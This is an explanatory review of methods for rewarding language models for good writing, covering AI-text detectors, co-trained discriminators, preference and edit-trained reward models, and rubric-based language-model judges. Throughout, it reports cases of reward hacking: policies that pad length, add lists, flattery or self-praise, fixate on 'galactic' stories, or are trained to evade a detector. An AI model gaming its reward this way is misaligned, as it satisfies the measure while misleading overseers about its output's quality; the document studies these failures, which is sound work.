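To build a detector, developers collect texts by people and by machines, label each with its source and train a classifier to predict the label. Let p_H(y) be the probability of a text y among the human texts and p_M(y) its probability among the machine texts. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible detector gives y this probability of being human:

$$h(y) = \frac{p_H(y)}{p_H(y)+p_M(y)}$$

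A passage that is nine times as probable among the machine texts as among the human ones scores 0.1. The formula doesn't measure quality, so a dull parish newsletter scores well if machines rarely write that way, and a clear, useful answer scores badly if it has the even structure typical of assistants. A result of "98% AI" is an estimate of how likely it is that a machine wrote the text, and doesn't mean that the text contains more slop than one rated 60%.

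*SlopBench* draws the same distinction. A model's prose can be easy to detect yet pleasant to read, or it can avoid every listed marker and still seem generic. *SlopBench* also cites Miklian and Katsos, who found that the features separating machine text from human text don't necessarily predict which human texts readers accuse of being machine-written. A detector may therefore be poor even at predicting which texts readers will suspect.

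Text that looks more human is sometimes also better written. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on good books, its excerpts became harder to detect and more popular with trained readers. But their training did not reward the model for its detector score, and a model rewarded for that might become harder to detect without writing better.

### Detectors mostly register assistant style

A detector's score also depends on which models wrote its training texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the assistants built from them. If detectors recognized machine-written text in general, they would flag text from both.

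The researchers took the openings of 100 human texts in each of five genres: scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. Each base model continued an opening of 75 to 100 tokens. The researchers asked its assistant counterpart to write the same kind of text on the same topic, beginning with the first 50 tokens of that opening. They removed the shared opening before running the detectors, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. The table shows the two most accurate of the seven detectors they tried.

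| Detector | Accuracy at telling assistants from people | Base-model texts flagged | Assistant texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.2% | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 90.9% | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Pangram classified about nine in ten of the base models' texts as human. Six of the seven detectors flagged the assistants' texts more often than the base models', and the exception, Fast-DetectGPT, also wrongly flagged many human texts. These detectors therefore seem to respond mostly to the style that post-training adds, which Anand and colleagues describe as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and very regular structure.

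In a second measurement, made without detectors, the researchers took each word in a text and found the longest run of words starting there that also appears verbatim in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In news articles, the average run was 11.7 words for the human originals, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the assistants. The order was the same in all five genres, but the differences were small for opinion pieces. The human figures may be inflated because the collection and the test texts share some sources. Still, base models stay closer than assistants to wording that people have already used.

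The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models had more human writing to imitate and the researchers screened their continuations for degenerate text. Anand and colleagues used different prompts on purpose, since a base model responds poorly to a chat request and an assistant given a bare passage tends to add remarks such as "Sure! Here is...". These choices may explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference of 89 percentage points.

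If a developer rewarded an assistant for a low detection rate, the assistant could raise its reward by writing like a base model again. It might lose some slop, such as needless hedging, but it might also lose the habit of answering the question, since base models often respond to instructions by copying boilerplate. A KL penalty would keep the model close to the original assistant, which would protect its useful habits but also preserve the style that the detector flags.

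### When every draft gets the same score

*SlopBench* tested whether Pangram's percentage could rank texts, which would let a developer treat 70% AI as better than 90%. The test used 18 texts of 65 to 544 words, written by six of the benchmark's models. Pangram rated every text 100% AI with high confidence, although the models came from both ends of the benchmark's range.

A saturated detector, which gives every draft the same score, would have no effect as a reward, because drafts with equal rewards leave the policy unchanged even if one is far better than the others. A penalty for listed phrases also ends up scoring all drafts the same, but only after the model has stopped using those phrases, while a saturated detector does so from the start, before anything has improved.

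Saturation is partly a matter of arithmetic. A classifier typically adds up its evidence into a raw score and then squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1:

| Raw scores of two drafts | Reported probability of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 50% and 88% |
| 7 and 9 | 99.91% and 99.99% |

The raw scores differ by 2 in both rows, but the percentages in the second row are almost equal, and rounding them to whole numbers removes the difference. Keeping the decimals might not help, because an update that divides by the group's standard deviation would magnify a gap of a few hundredths of a point, which may be only noise. *SlopBench* cautions that any such variation would need its own validation before being used to measure slop.

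Eighteen texts and one version of one detector aren't enough to show that all detectors saturate, but the result is consistent with the larger study, in which Pangram flagged 98.5% of assistant texts.

Saturation doesn't make a detector safe to use as a target either. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) found that training a language model against a detector could weaken the detector with little loss of fluency, and could make it perform worse than chance with a larger loss. A low detection rate after such training is weak evidence that the writing improved, because the model has in effect been trained to evade the detector.

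### Updating the detector along with the model

A fixed detector describes the model as it was when the detector's developers collected their examples. Once the policy changes its habits, the description is out of date. In co-training, the developer keeps updating the detector, usually called a discriminator in this setting:

1. The policy writes a batch of drafts.
2. The developer trains the discriminator to tell these drafts from a set of reference texts.
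3. The discriminator scores the drafts, and the policy trains on those scores.
4. The cycle starts again with new drafts.

An invented example shows how this could counter displacement. Suppose people name the heroine Clara in 1% of their stories and Nora in another 1%, while the policy begins by using Clara in 20% and Nora in 1%. By the formula above, a discriminator that receives only the name would give the following probabilities that the story is human-written:

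| The policy's habit | Fixed: Clara | Fixed: Nora | Updated: Clara | Updated: Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara 20%, Nora 1% | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Clara 1%, Nora 20% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Clara 1%, Nora 1% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fixed discriminator keeps rewarding the name Nora even after the policy overuses Nora as it once overused Clara. The updated discriminator penalizes whichever name the policy currently overuses, without anyone having to notice the new habit or add it to a list. The penalty stops when the policy uses the name as often as human writers do.

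Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared fixed and updated discriminators on ordinary chat replies. Their reference texts came from GPT-5-Chat, and the policies were small open models. With D for the discriminator's raw score, training minimized

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{reference}) - D(\text{draft})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two replies score the same and falls to 0.13 when the reference leads by 2. With a fixed discriminator, reward hacking set in after about 300 updates, when the model began producing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike GPT-5-Chat's. With an updated one, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

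Training with the updated discriminator also led to better replies. GPT-4o scored a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 50.0 before training, 50.6 after it learned to imitate the reference replies, and 52.1 after co-training. Human judges preferred the co-trained models more than half the time in almost all comparisons. Selection may explain part of the apparent stability, because the researchers chose the saved copy with the highest GPT-4o score among those with replies of acceptable length.

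However, this discriminator distinguished one model's text from another's. The policy learned to sound like GPT-5-Chat, and the reward would have favored copying any slop in that model's replies. Replacing the reference texts with good human prose would remove that problem but might make the two sources too easy to tell apart. Ye and colleagues got worse results when they skipped the initial round of imitation, and they suspect this was because the discriminator could distinguish the sources too easily early in training.

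Co-training can also run into trouble once the policy learns to fool the discriminator. In the last row of the table, both names score 50%, so the discriminator is guessing and its scores no longer help the policy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found in *Escaping the Verifier* that training became unstable with a classifier that judged one answer at a time. They replaced it with a critic that compares the policy's answer with an expert's answer to the same prompt and can declare a tie. The policy earns a full point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

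They tried this on poetry, among other tasks. The resulting model's poems beat expert poems 19.1 percentage points more often than those of models trained with the other methods they compared. GPT-5 was the judge, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the model's poems.

A discriminator that trains only on the latest drafts may also stop detecting old faults, which would let the policy return to them. Cai and colleagues therefore kept past answers to train the critic on. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly adds older answers to the discriminator's training, while the policy trains only on new ones. Dynalize, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, updates written penalties instead of a discriminator, which also allowed longer training before quality declined.

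### A test with musicians

The most direct test of whether a discriminator can prevent repetitive output comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords, without access to upcoming notes. Their basic reward measured how well the chords suited the melody, and the model learned to raise it by repeating a few safe chords.

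To discourage this, the researchers already penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician complained about an earlier system trained with such a rule that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

They then added a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with those of real songs. If D is its estimated probability that a sequence is real, the extra reward is

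$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1-D)$$

which is 0.7 when D is 50% and 2.3 when D is 90%. Dull sequences that suit the melody now lose reward because they don't resemble real songs, and realistic sequences that ignore the melody lose reward because they don't fit it.

If the discriminator learns much faster than the policy, it soon rejects everything and the policy has nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by updating the discriminator less often than the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated it once every five. After that, they updated it only when the policy had caught up, meaning that the average extra reward over the last three policy updates was above 1 (a D of about 63%). They updated it only 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates.

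The table shows results on melodies held back from training. Harmony is the share of time that the melody's note belongs to the current chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 37% | 29.5 |
| Reward without discriminator | 48% | 20.8 |
| Reward with discriminator | 50% | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 73% | 27.9 |

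The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The improvement in diversity persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, but the small gain in harmony was within the variation between runs.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They rated the one with the discriminator highest for how well it adapted, how quickly it adapted, and how much control they felt. Its lead over the earlier system was statistically significant for speed and control. But the earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and lacked a term that encourages varied output, so the ratings can't show how much the discriminator contributed.

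When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward for realism, harmony fell from 50% to 46% and diversity dropped slightly. When they removed all the fixed rules, the model began producing invalid chord sequences, even with the discriminator still in place. The discriminator was effective as one part of a reward that also measured fit with the melody and enforced a few simple rules.

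The study is relevant to prose because repeating two safe chords is much like naming every heroine Elara. A discriminator can penalize either habit without a list of patterns to avoid. Prose would be harder in at least two ways. The music model chose from a fixed vocabulary of chord symbols, whereas a discriminator for prose could rely on trivial signs such as em dashes and soon reject every draft. The music model also had a fairly direct measure of how well its chords fit the melody, but there is no equally simple measure of whether an essay makes sense.

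How well a discriminator works as a reward also depends on the quality of its reference material. Published songs have already passed some test of quality, so sounding like them is a reasonable goal. But human prose in general includes padded essays and careless emails, and a discriminator that treats all of it as correct will reward a policy for imitating any of it.

### Teaching a detector to tell good from poor

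A developer can instead train the detector to judge whether a text is good or poor. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, did this for Chinese greetings, the short messages people send at festivals or when a friend buys a car. Their detector was a language model with a judging prompt, and they trained it by improving the prompt.

A second language model, the generator, tried to write greetings that were bad in ways the detector would miss. One of its first strategies was to include a phrase that sounded slightly old-fashioned. The detector's initial instructions included checking for sincere feeling rather than polite stock phrases. The generator received feedback to be subtler whenever the detector caught a bad greeting, and feedback went into the judging prompt whenever the detector missed one. The researchers also tested the detector on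 real greetings labeled good or bad, so that it wouldn't learn only from the generator's examples.

The researchers tested the finished detector on 1,000 greetings that users had often clicked on and copied and 1,000 that they had mostly ignored. It accepted 97.7% of the popular greetings but also about 27% of the unpopular ones. They then froze the prompt and used the detector's verdict, 1 for good and 0 for bad, as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Trained evaluators who worked separately from the research team rated the resulting greetings, and the table shows the share that met their standard.

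| Model | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen after ordinary fine-tuning | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen with the detector as reward | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model | 93.0% | 85.6% |

The evaluators' average score for creativity, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.96 to 2.65 with the detector as reward, compared with 2.37 with ordinary fine-tuning. The detector accepted 96.6% of the trained model's greetings for common occasions and 93.4% for the others, only slightly more than the human evaluators did. If the model had been exploiting the detector heavily, the gap between the detector's and the evaluators' acceptance rates should have been much larger.

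This is good evidence that training on a quality detector can improve short texts. It doesn't show that the contest with the generator was necessary, because Wei and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the original judging prompt. A conventional reward model, used after fine-tuning, came within about one percentage point of the detector. The researchers also did not test whether the greetings became more alike, which a reader who received several would notice.

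A yes-or-no reward also has less effect as the policy improves. If each draft independently has a 95% chance of passing, all the drafts in a group of eight will pass about two-thirds of the time, and those groups won't change the policy. The detector can't distinguish an acceptable greeting from a memorable one, so further progress would require a finer score.

Another option is to keep the comparison with real work but include poor examples of it. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, use this approach for video. They point out that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns to recognize realness, and may do so from flaws that no viewer would notice. They therefore add genuine videos that are poor in some respect, such as having little motion. With ℓ for the reward model's raw score, training minimizes

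$$\log\big(1+e^{\,\ell(\text{generated})-\ell(\text{good})}\big) + 0.5\,\log\big(1+e^{\,\ell(\text{poor})-\ell(\text{good})}\big)$$

The first term ranks good real videos above generated ones, and the second ranks good real videos above poor real ones. Suppose a good video and a poor one both score 2. Training a discriminator only on realness would not separate their scores, but the second term adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the poor video's score to −1 reduces that to 0.02. The second term also stays useful when generated videos become hard to tell from real ones and an ordinary discriminator's accuracy falls toward chance.

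Su and colleagues found that a fixed reward model led to worse image quality. Updating the reward model helped at first, but the generator then collapsed into producing nearly motionless videos, and the share of test videos with clear motion fell from 68% to below 20%. Their complete method also stopped pushing up a generated video's score once it matched a real video's, and it kept the generated videos' features close to those of good real videos. This method avoided the collapse and produced more motion than the original model, though with poorer image quality.

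The study doesn't test the poor examples by themselves. The runs that collapsed apparently used them too, since Su and colleagues say that only the generator's objective differed. Poor examples may make the score a better measure of quality, but they don't seem enough to keep training stable.

For prose, the poor examples could be padded articles and empty memos that people wrote, so that a policy couldn't earn a high reward just for sounding human. But the developer's choice of examples would determine what the detector counts as poor. If every bad example is full of clichés, the detector may do little more than count clichés, and a dull page without them will pass.

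## Reward models trained on readers' choices and editors' corrections

A reward model learns to score writing from pairs of texts in which people have marked the one they prefer. It can pick up qualities that nobody has been able to state as a rule. It also picks up any incidental features that distinguish the preferred texts, and a language model trained on its scores can exploit those features.

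### How pairs become a score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. The reward model takes a prompt x and a text y and gives the text a single number, r(x, y). The probability that a reader prefers text a to text b depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

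If two texts have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring text's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each recorded choice. A pair ranked correctly by 3 points adds 0.05 to this loss, while a pair ranked wrongly by 3 points adds 3.05, so training concentrates on the mistakes.

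A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The formula also sets no maximum score, so a policy may always find a text that the reward model scores a little higher.

Each choice applies to a whole text, so the reward model has to infer which differences mattered. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that scored only whether an answer contained a list would fit those choices by giving each answer with a list a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. People may have chosen many of those answers for their content, but a language model trained on the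 score could get the bonus by putting a list in every answer, whatever the content.

### Surface cues that raise the score

To separate such cues from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate one cue at a time in answers to 100 questions per cue. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the changes looked like this:

- Length: a short sentence grows into a long one full of needless detail.
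- Structure: the benefits become a numbered list.
- Jargon: healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
- Flattery: the answer praises the user's "insightful question".
- Vagueness: a specific claim about visceral fat gives way to "supports health, and enhances well-being".

GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer back into a normal one. The researchers compared the exaggerated answer with this rewrite, so that any traces of machine rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs.

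The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. On average, the exaggerated cue correlated +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since a majority of three quick judgments could easily have been different.

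Lists were the exception. The reward models and the people both strongly favored them, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so the two disagreed on about 41% of the flattery pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues partly repaired the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and trained the model to keep ranking the other answer higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by about 5 for lists and 4 for flattery. The models had not scored lists or flattery higher than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. Developers can build such pairs only for cues they already know about.

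Policies do exploit these cues. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared several versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on creative-writing tasks. Responses averaged 1,872 in length after training against a reward model with a single score, compared with 1,251 after training by imitation. The part of the response in which the model explained or praised its own work grew from 125 to 417. With a different kind of reward model and update, the two figures were 1,292 and 58, so the padding came from the particular reward and is not inevitable in reinforcement learning.

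### Learning from an editor's corrections

A choice between two drafts gives little guidance when both are bad. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used editors' corrections instead. Their data pairs each of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs with a version that an expert writer edited, typically in about eight places. The two versions share much of their content, so they differ mostly where the editor objected to something, such as a cliché or unnecessary exposition. Each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10.

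The researchers trained several Writing Quality Reward Models on 1,000 of these pairs. The best was a fairly small model that learned both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict a paragraph's score. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, and its scores can't go above 10.

The researchers tested it on 4,729 judgments from five existing datasets. The table shows how often the edit-trained model, the Pangram detector and Skywork, a reward model built for general chat, picked the text that people had judged better.

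| Texts compared | Edit-trained | Pangram | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine writing | 99.8% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Long stories by people and machines | 80.6% | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| Two human imitations or originals | 67.3% | 47.3% | 34.0% |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 60.5% |

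The average of 74.3% makes the edit-trained model look better at judging prose than it is. The first row only requires picking the human text, and a detector does that perfectly. Without that row, the edit-trained model averages 68% and Pangram 56%. The edit-trained model's advantage is in the third and fourth rows, where identifying machine text isn't enough to choose correctly. In the last row it does no better than chance, so it can't predict what the general public will choose.

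The model responds to small improvements. When the researchers applied an editor's changes to a draft one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each change, although they had trained the model only on drafts with all the changes or none.

The model's training data contained no text originally written by a person. To make the model useful for judging good human prose, the researchers retrained it with 180 published paragraphs. They scored every paragraph by an award-winning author 10 and every paragraph by an MFA student 7.5. They chose these scores themselves, so the upper end of the scale partly reflects who wrote a text.

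### Choosing among twenty edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the original edit-trained model to select texts. They took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the editors' work, found and rewrote weak passages in each draft, producing 20 edited versions of each. The researchers discarded any version that scored below the original, then kept the highest-scoring version and another chosen at random.

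In a blind comparison, nine professional writers ranked the original, the random edit and the top-scoring edit, with three writers ranking each set. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the original, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the top-scoring edit. Choosing the top-scoring edit over a random one therefore improved the average rank more than random editing alone did.

The writers agreed with the model's ranking of two versions 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer chose the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

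This is good evidence for using the reward model to choose among drafts, but training a policy on the score would optimize it much more strongly. By the formula for best-of-n, picking one of 20 versions moves the output about 2 nats from the editing model's usual distribution. The editing model doesn't change, so errors in the score don't compound from one batch of edits to the next. In reinforcement learning they can, because each update changes the texts that the reward model scores next.

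Small differences also matter more in training. Suppose all 16 drafts in a group score within half a point of each other. The writers' judgments suggest the ranking within such a group is only slightly better than guessing, but the update would still favor the drafts at the top. No one in this study trained a policy on the score, so the study doesn't show how long the score would keep agreeing with writers during training.

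### Reddit votes as a reward

A developer needs far more than 1,282 pairs to train a story-writing policy. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its 43,827 training pairs from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the preferred one.

Votes reflect many things besides quality, so the researchers filtered the data. They removed stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar vote counts. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The more popular story was still the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. In a test with a small model, skipping this length balancing produced a reward model that strongly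 favored longer stories.

The best Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the data had 8 billion parameters and matched readers' votes on 78% of unseen pairs of stories written by people. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed crowd workers the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time.

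On the benchmark of Chakrabarty and colleagues, the *LitBench* model scored 67% at comparing two human texts, about the same as the edit-trained model. It scored 50% at comparing human with machine writing and 48% at comparing machine drafts with edited versions. *StoryAlign* (2026) found a similar weakness across the reward models it tested, which often ranked machine-written stories above human ones. A policy in training produces only machine text, so a reward model's accuracy matters most on that text.

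### How the stories became galactic

Baldo and colleagues used the *LitBench* model as the only reward for training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through post-training. Over 200 steps, the policy wrote stories for prompts from the same Reddit forum. As an outside measure, the researchers tested saved copies of the policy on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test. Each copy wrote 96 stories, and a language model, GLM 5.2, graded each one on 22 criteria. The results, rescaled to 0–100, appear below next to those from a second run that used the researchers' remedy, Dynalize.

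| Reward | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the model was trained with the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell 4.1 points from its peak. This run led the other by 1.26 points on the reward-model score, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that readers should prefer its stories about 78% of the time. The benchmark ranked the other run higher.

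The run that used only the reward model ended with "galactic" in almost every story. Repetition also spread to the reasoning that the model writes before a story, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum rose from 1% to 59%.

The reason for the fixation on galaxies is unclear. Readers' votes don't seem to explain it, since Fein and colleagues found that long passages of world-building counted slightly against a story. Length offers a better clue. They had removed all stories over 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, from the training data, but by step 25 of the run with Dynalize, the policy was writing highly rewarded stories of well over 2,000 words. The reward model had never been trained on readers' choices between stories that long, so its scores for them were extrapolations. Balancing the lengths within the training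 data couldn't prevent a problem with stories longer than any in the data.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize keeps the reward model and adds penalties for bad habits as they appear:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores and the list of current penalties.
2. It looks for flaws in the stories that scored above their group's average, because those are the ones that training reinforces. It describes any new flaw in a sentence or two, precisely enough to check in a single story.
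3. The flaw must appear in stories for at least two prompts. A second check by a language model rejects it if an existing penalty already covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every new story against all the current penalties.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the stories sampled at a step triggers it. It can return later if the habit does.

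The policy keeps training while GLM 5.2 works, and the new list takes effect with the next batch of stories. If B_t is the list of penalties at step t, the reward for story y is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score, and h_j is 1 if the judge finds flaw j in the story and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented example, one story scores 12.6 and has three listed flaws, while another scores 11.5 and has none. The penalties reduce the first to 11.1, so the second now has the higher reward. With only one flaw, the first story would still win, at 12.1.

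The creative-writing run produced 15 penalties. These are some of them, with the step at which each entered the list:

| Step | Flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 15 | Garbled words or stray foreign characters in mid-sentence |
| 25 | Excessive length, with added scenes and epilogues |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a planetary or cosmic scale |
| 95 | A villain or skeptic won over at once by a short speech |
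| 135 | A twist revealing that a character's harmful act was secretly heroic |

These descriptions are broader than a list of banned words. If a developer banned "galactic", the policy could write "interstellar" and tell the same story. A penalty for cosmic stakes would apply to both versions, as long as the judge recognizes the stakes in each.

Many of the penalties also overlap. Five of the 15 mention padding or excessive length, so a rambling story could lose several half-points for much the same fault. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with the reward model on its own. A simple length limit might have achieved part of the improvement without needing a judge to check every story, as Dynalize does.

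A half-point penalty also won't discourage a flaw that raises the reward model's score by more than half a point. *RLMR* (2025) describes a stricter method, which adjusts the rewards so that a draft that breaks an instruction in the prompt always receives a negative advantage, however well it scores for writing. Human evaluators preferred the resulting texts. This method makes sense for a clear requirement, but it would be risky for something like a sentimental ending, which some stories need.

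### Why retraining the reward model didn't help

Dynalize can act only after a bad habit has appeared. Baldo and colleagues also tested it on a model that replies to counselling patients, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share at first rose in the same way, and nothing countered the habit until a penalty explicitly covered it.

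For counselling, the researchers tried to fix the reward model itself, using the flaws that Dynalize had found. As preferred examples, they took replies that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter on the original reward model. They paired each with a reply to the same patient that triggered at least one penalty. This gave them about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model.

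The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.61% against 78.48%). When a policy was trained on it without penalties, the policy's score on the outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Running Dynalize with the new reward model revealed mostly different flaws. Many of the original flaws involved saying too much, but one of the new ones was replying with only "Night." or "Talk soon."

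The retraining had apparently replaced one weakness with another, much as banning some names leads a model to repeat others. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs didn't reveal the new weakness, because those pairs didn't contain the replies the policy would later learn to write. The researchers tried only one round of retraining, and only for counselling, so repeated rounds might do better.

### What human readers could check

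The evidence that Dynalize improves stories comes entirely from GLM 5.2's grades, and GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties. If it is biased against epilogues, for example, it could penalize them in training and then give higher grades to stories without them. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations, and both sets of grades showed a similar or larger advantage for Dynalize. They didn't repeat this check for the stories.

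Other language models might share the same tastes. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality. A language-model judge favored the machine stories on all 11 dimensions of creativity and gave every one of them a perfect score for originality. GLM 5.2's grades can't have been so uniform, since they separated the two runs by 5.7 points, but they don't show whether a reader would notice the difference or agree about which run was better.

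The most useful comparison for readers would be between the final Dynalize policy, which scored 60.5, and the other run's policy at its peak, which scored 58.9. Stopping the other run at its peak would have closed more than two-thirds of the final gap between the runs without any penalties. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the remaining difference of 1.6 points could be too small for readers to notice.

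The readers would need time to judge the stories. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the matter, argues that people who vote after a few seconds reward polish and miss failures of coherence. In one story it describes, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Quick votes on single stories would also miss the similarity among stories, the most obvious fault of the run without penalties. The benchmark grades each story separately, so a story about a galactic empire may lose no points for resembling the other 95, but someone who read ten in a row would notice the resemblance by the third.

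## Language-model judges and written criteria as a reward

A language-model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare texts. The developer does not need to collect human choices, because the prompt can describe in plain English what to look for. The developer can write a question such as "Does each character sound different?" and add it to the reward the same day. But general models are poor at recognizing slop, and a judge that rates some of it as good writing will reward the model being trained for producing more.

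### From a rubric to a number

A rubric is the written list of criteria that the judge applies. Most often, the judge decides whether the text meets each criterion, and a program calculates the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here s_k is 1 if the judge finds that the text meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. A rubric can also list faults, and the text earns a fault's points by avoiding it.

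Suppose a 10-point rubric for a story about a lighthouse keeper gives 3 points if the keeper makes a hard decision and 3 if the ending follows from it. It also gives 1 point each for a sound, a smell, some weather and a line of dialogue. One draft has the decision and all four details, but its ending doesn't follow from the decision, so it scores 0.7. Another has the decision and a fitting ending but none of the details, so it scores 0.6. The first draft gets the higher reward because the four easy details are worth 4 points and the ending only 3.

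The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score, or compare two texts and choose the better one. Its preferences and mistakes affect the reward in every case.

### Why bias builds up during training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for a text y, written in response to a prompt x, as the sum of true quality, bias and noise:

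$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

The bias B covers anything other than quality that the judge consistently favors, such as length or flattery. The noise ε is random grading error. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises average bias while average true quality stays level or falls.

Random error in a judge's scores mostly averages out over many gradings, but bias doesn't. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any story that ends with a sentence praising itself, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. A single grading gives almost no information about the effect of self-praise. Over 100 gradings, the standard deviation of the average error falls to about 0.1, while the bonus is still 0.5. Better plots also earn a consistent reward, but a model can learn to add a sentence of praise much more easily than it can learn to plot. Once the model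 has made the easy improvements in quality, much of the remaining difference in reward between drafts may come from bias.

With a real judge, nobody can observe the three parts separately. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a known bias. One judge grades an answer against the rubric, another checks for a single habit, and the reward is the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the habit is present. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with bonuses for specific words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of question type and bonus.

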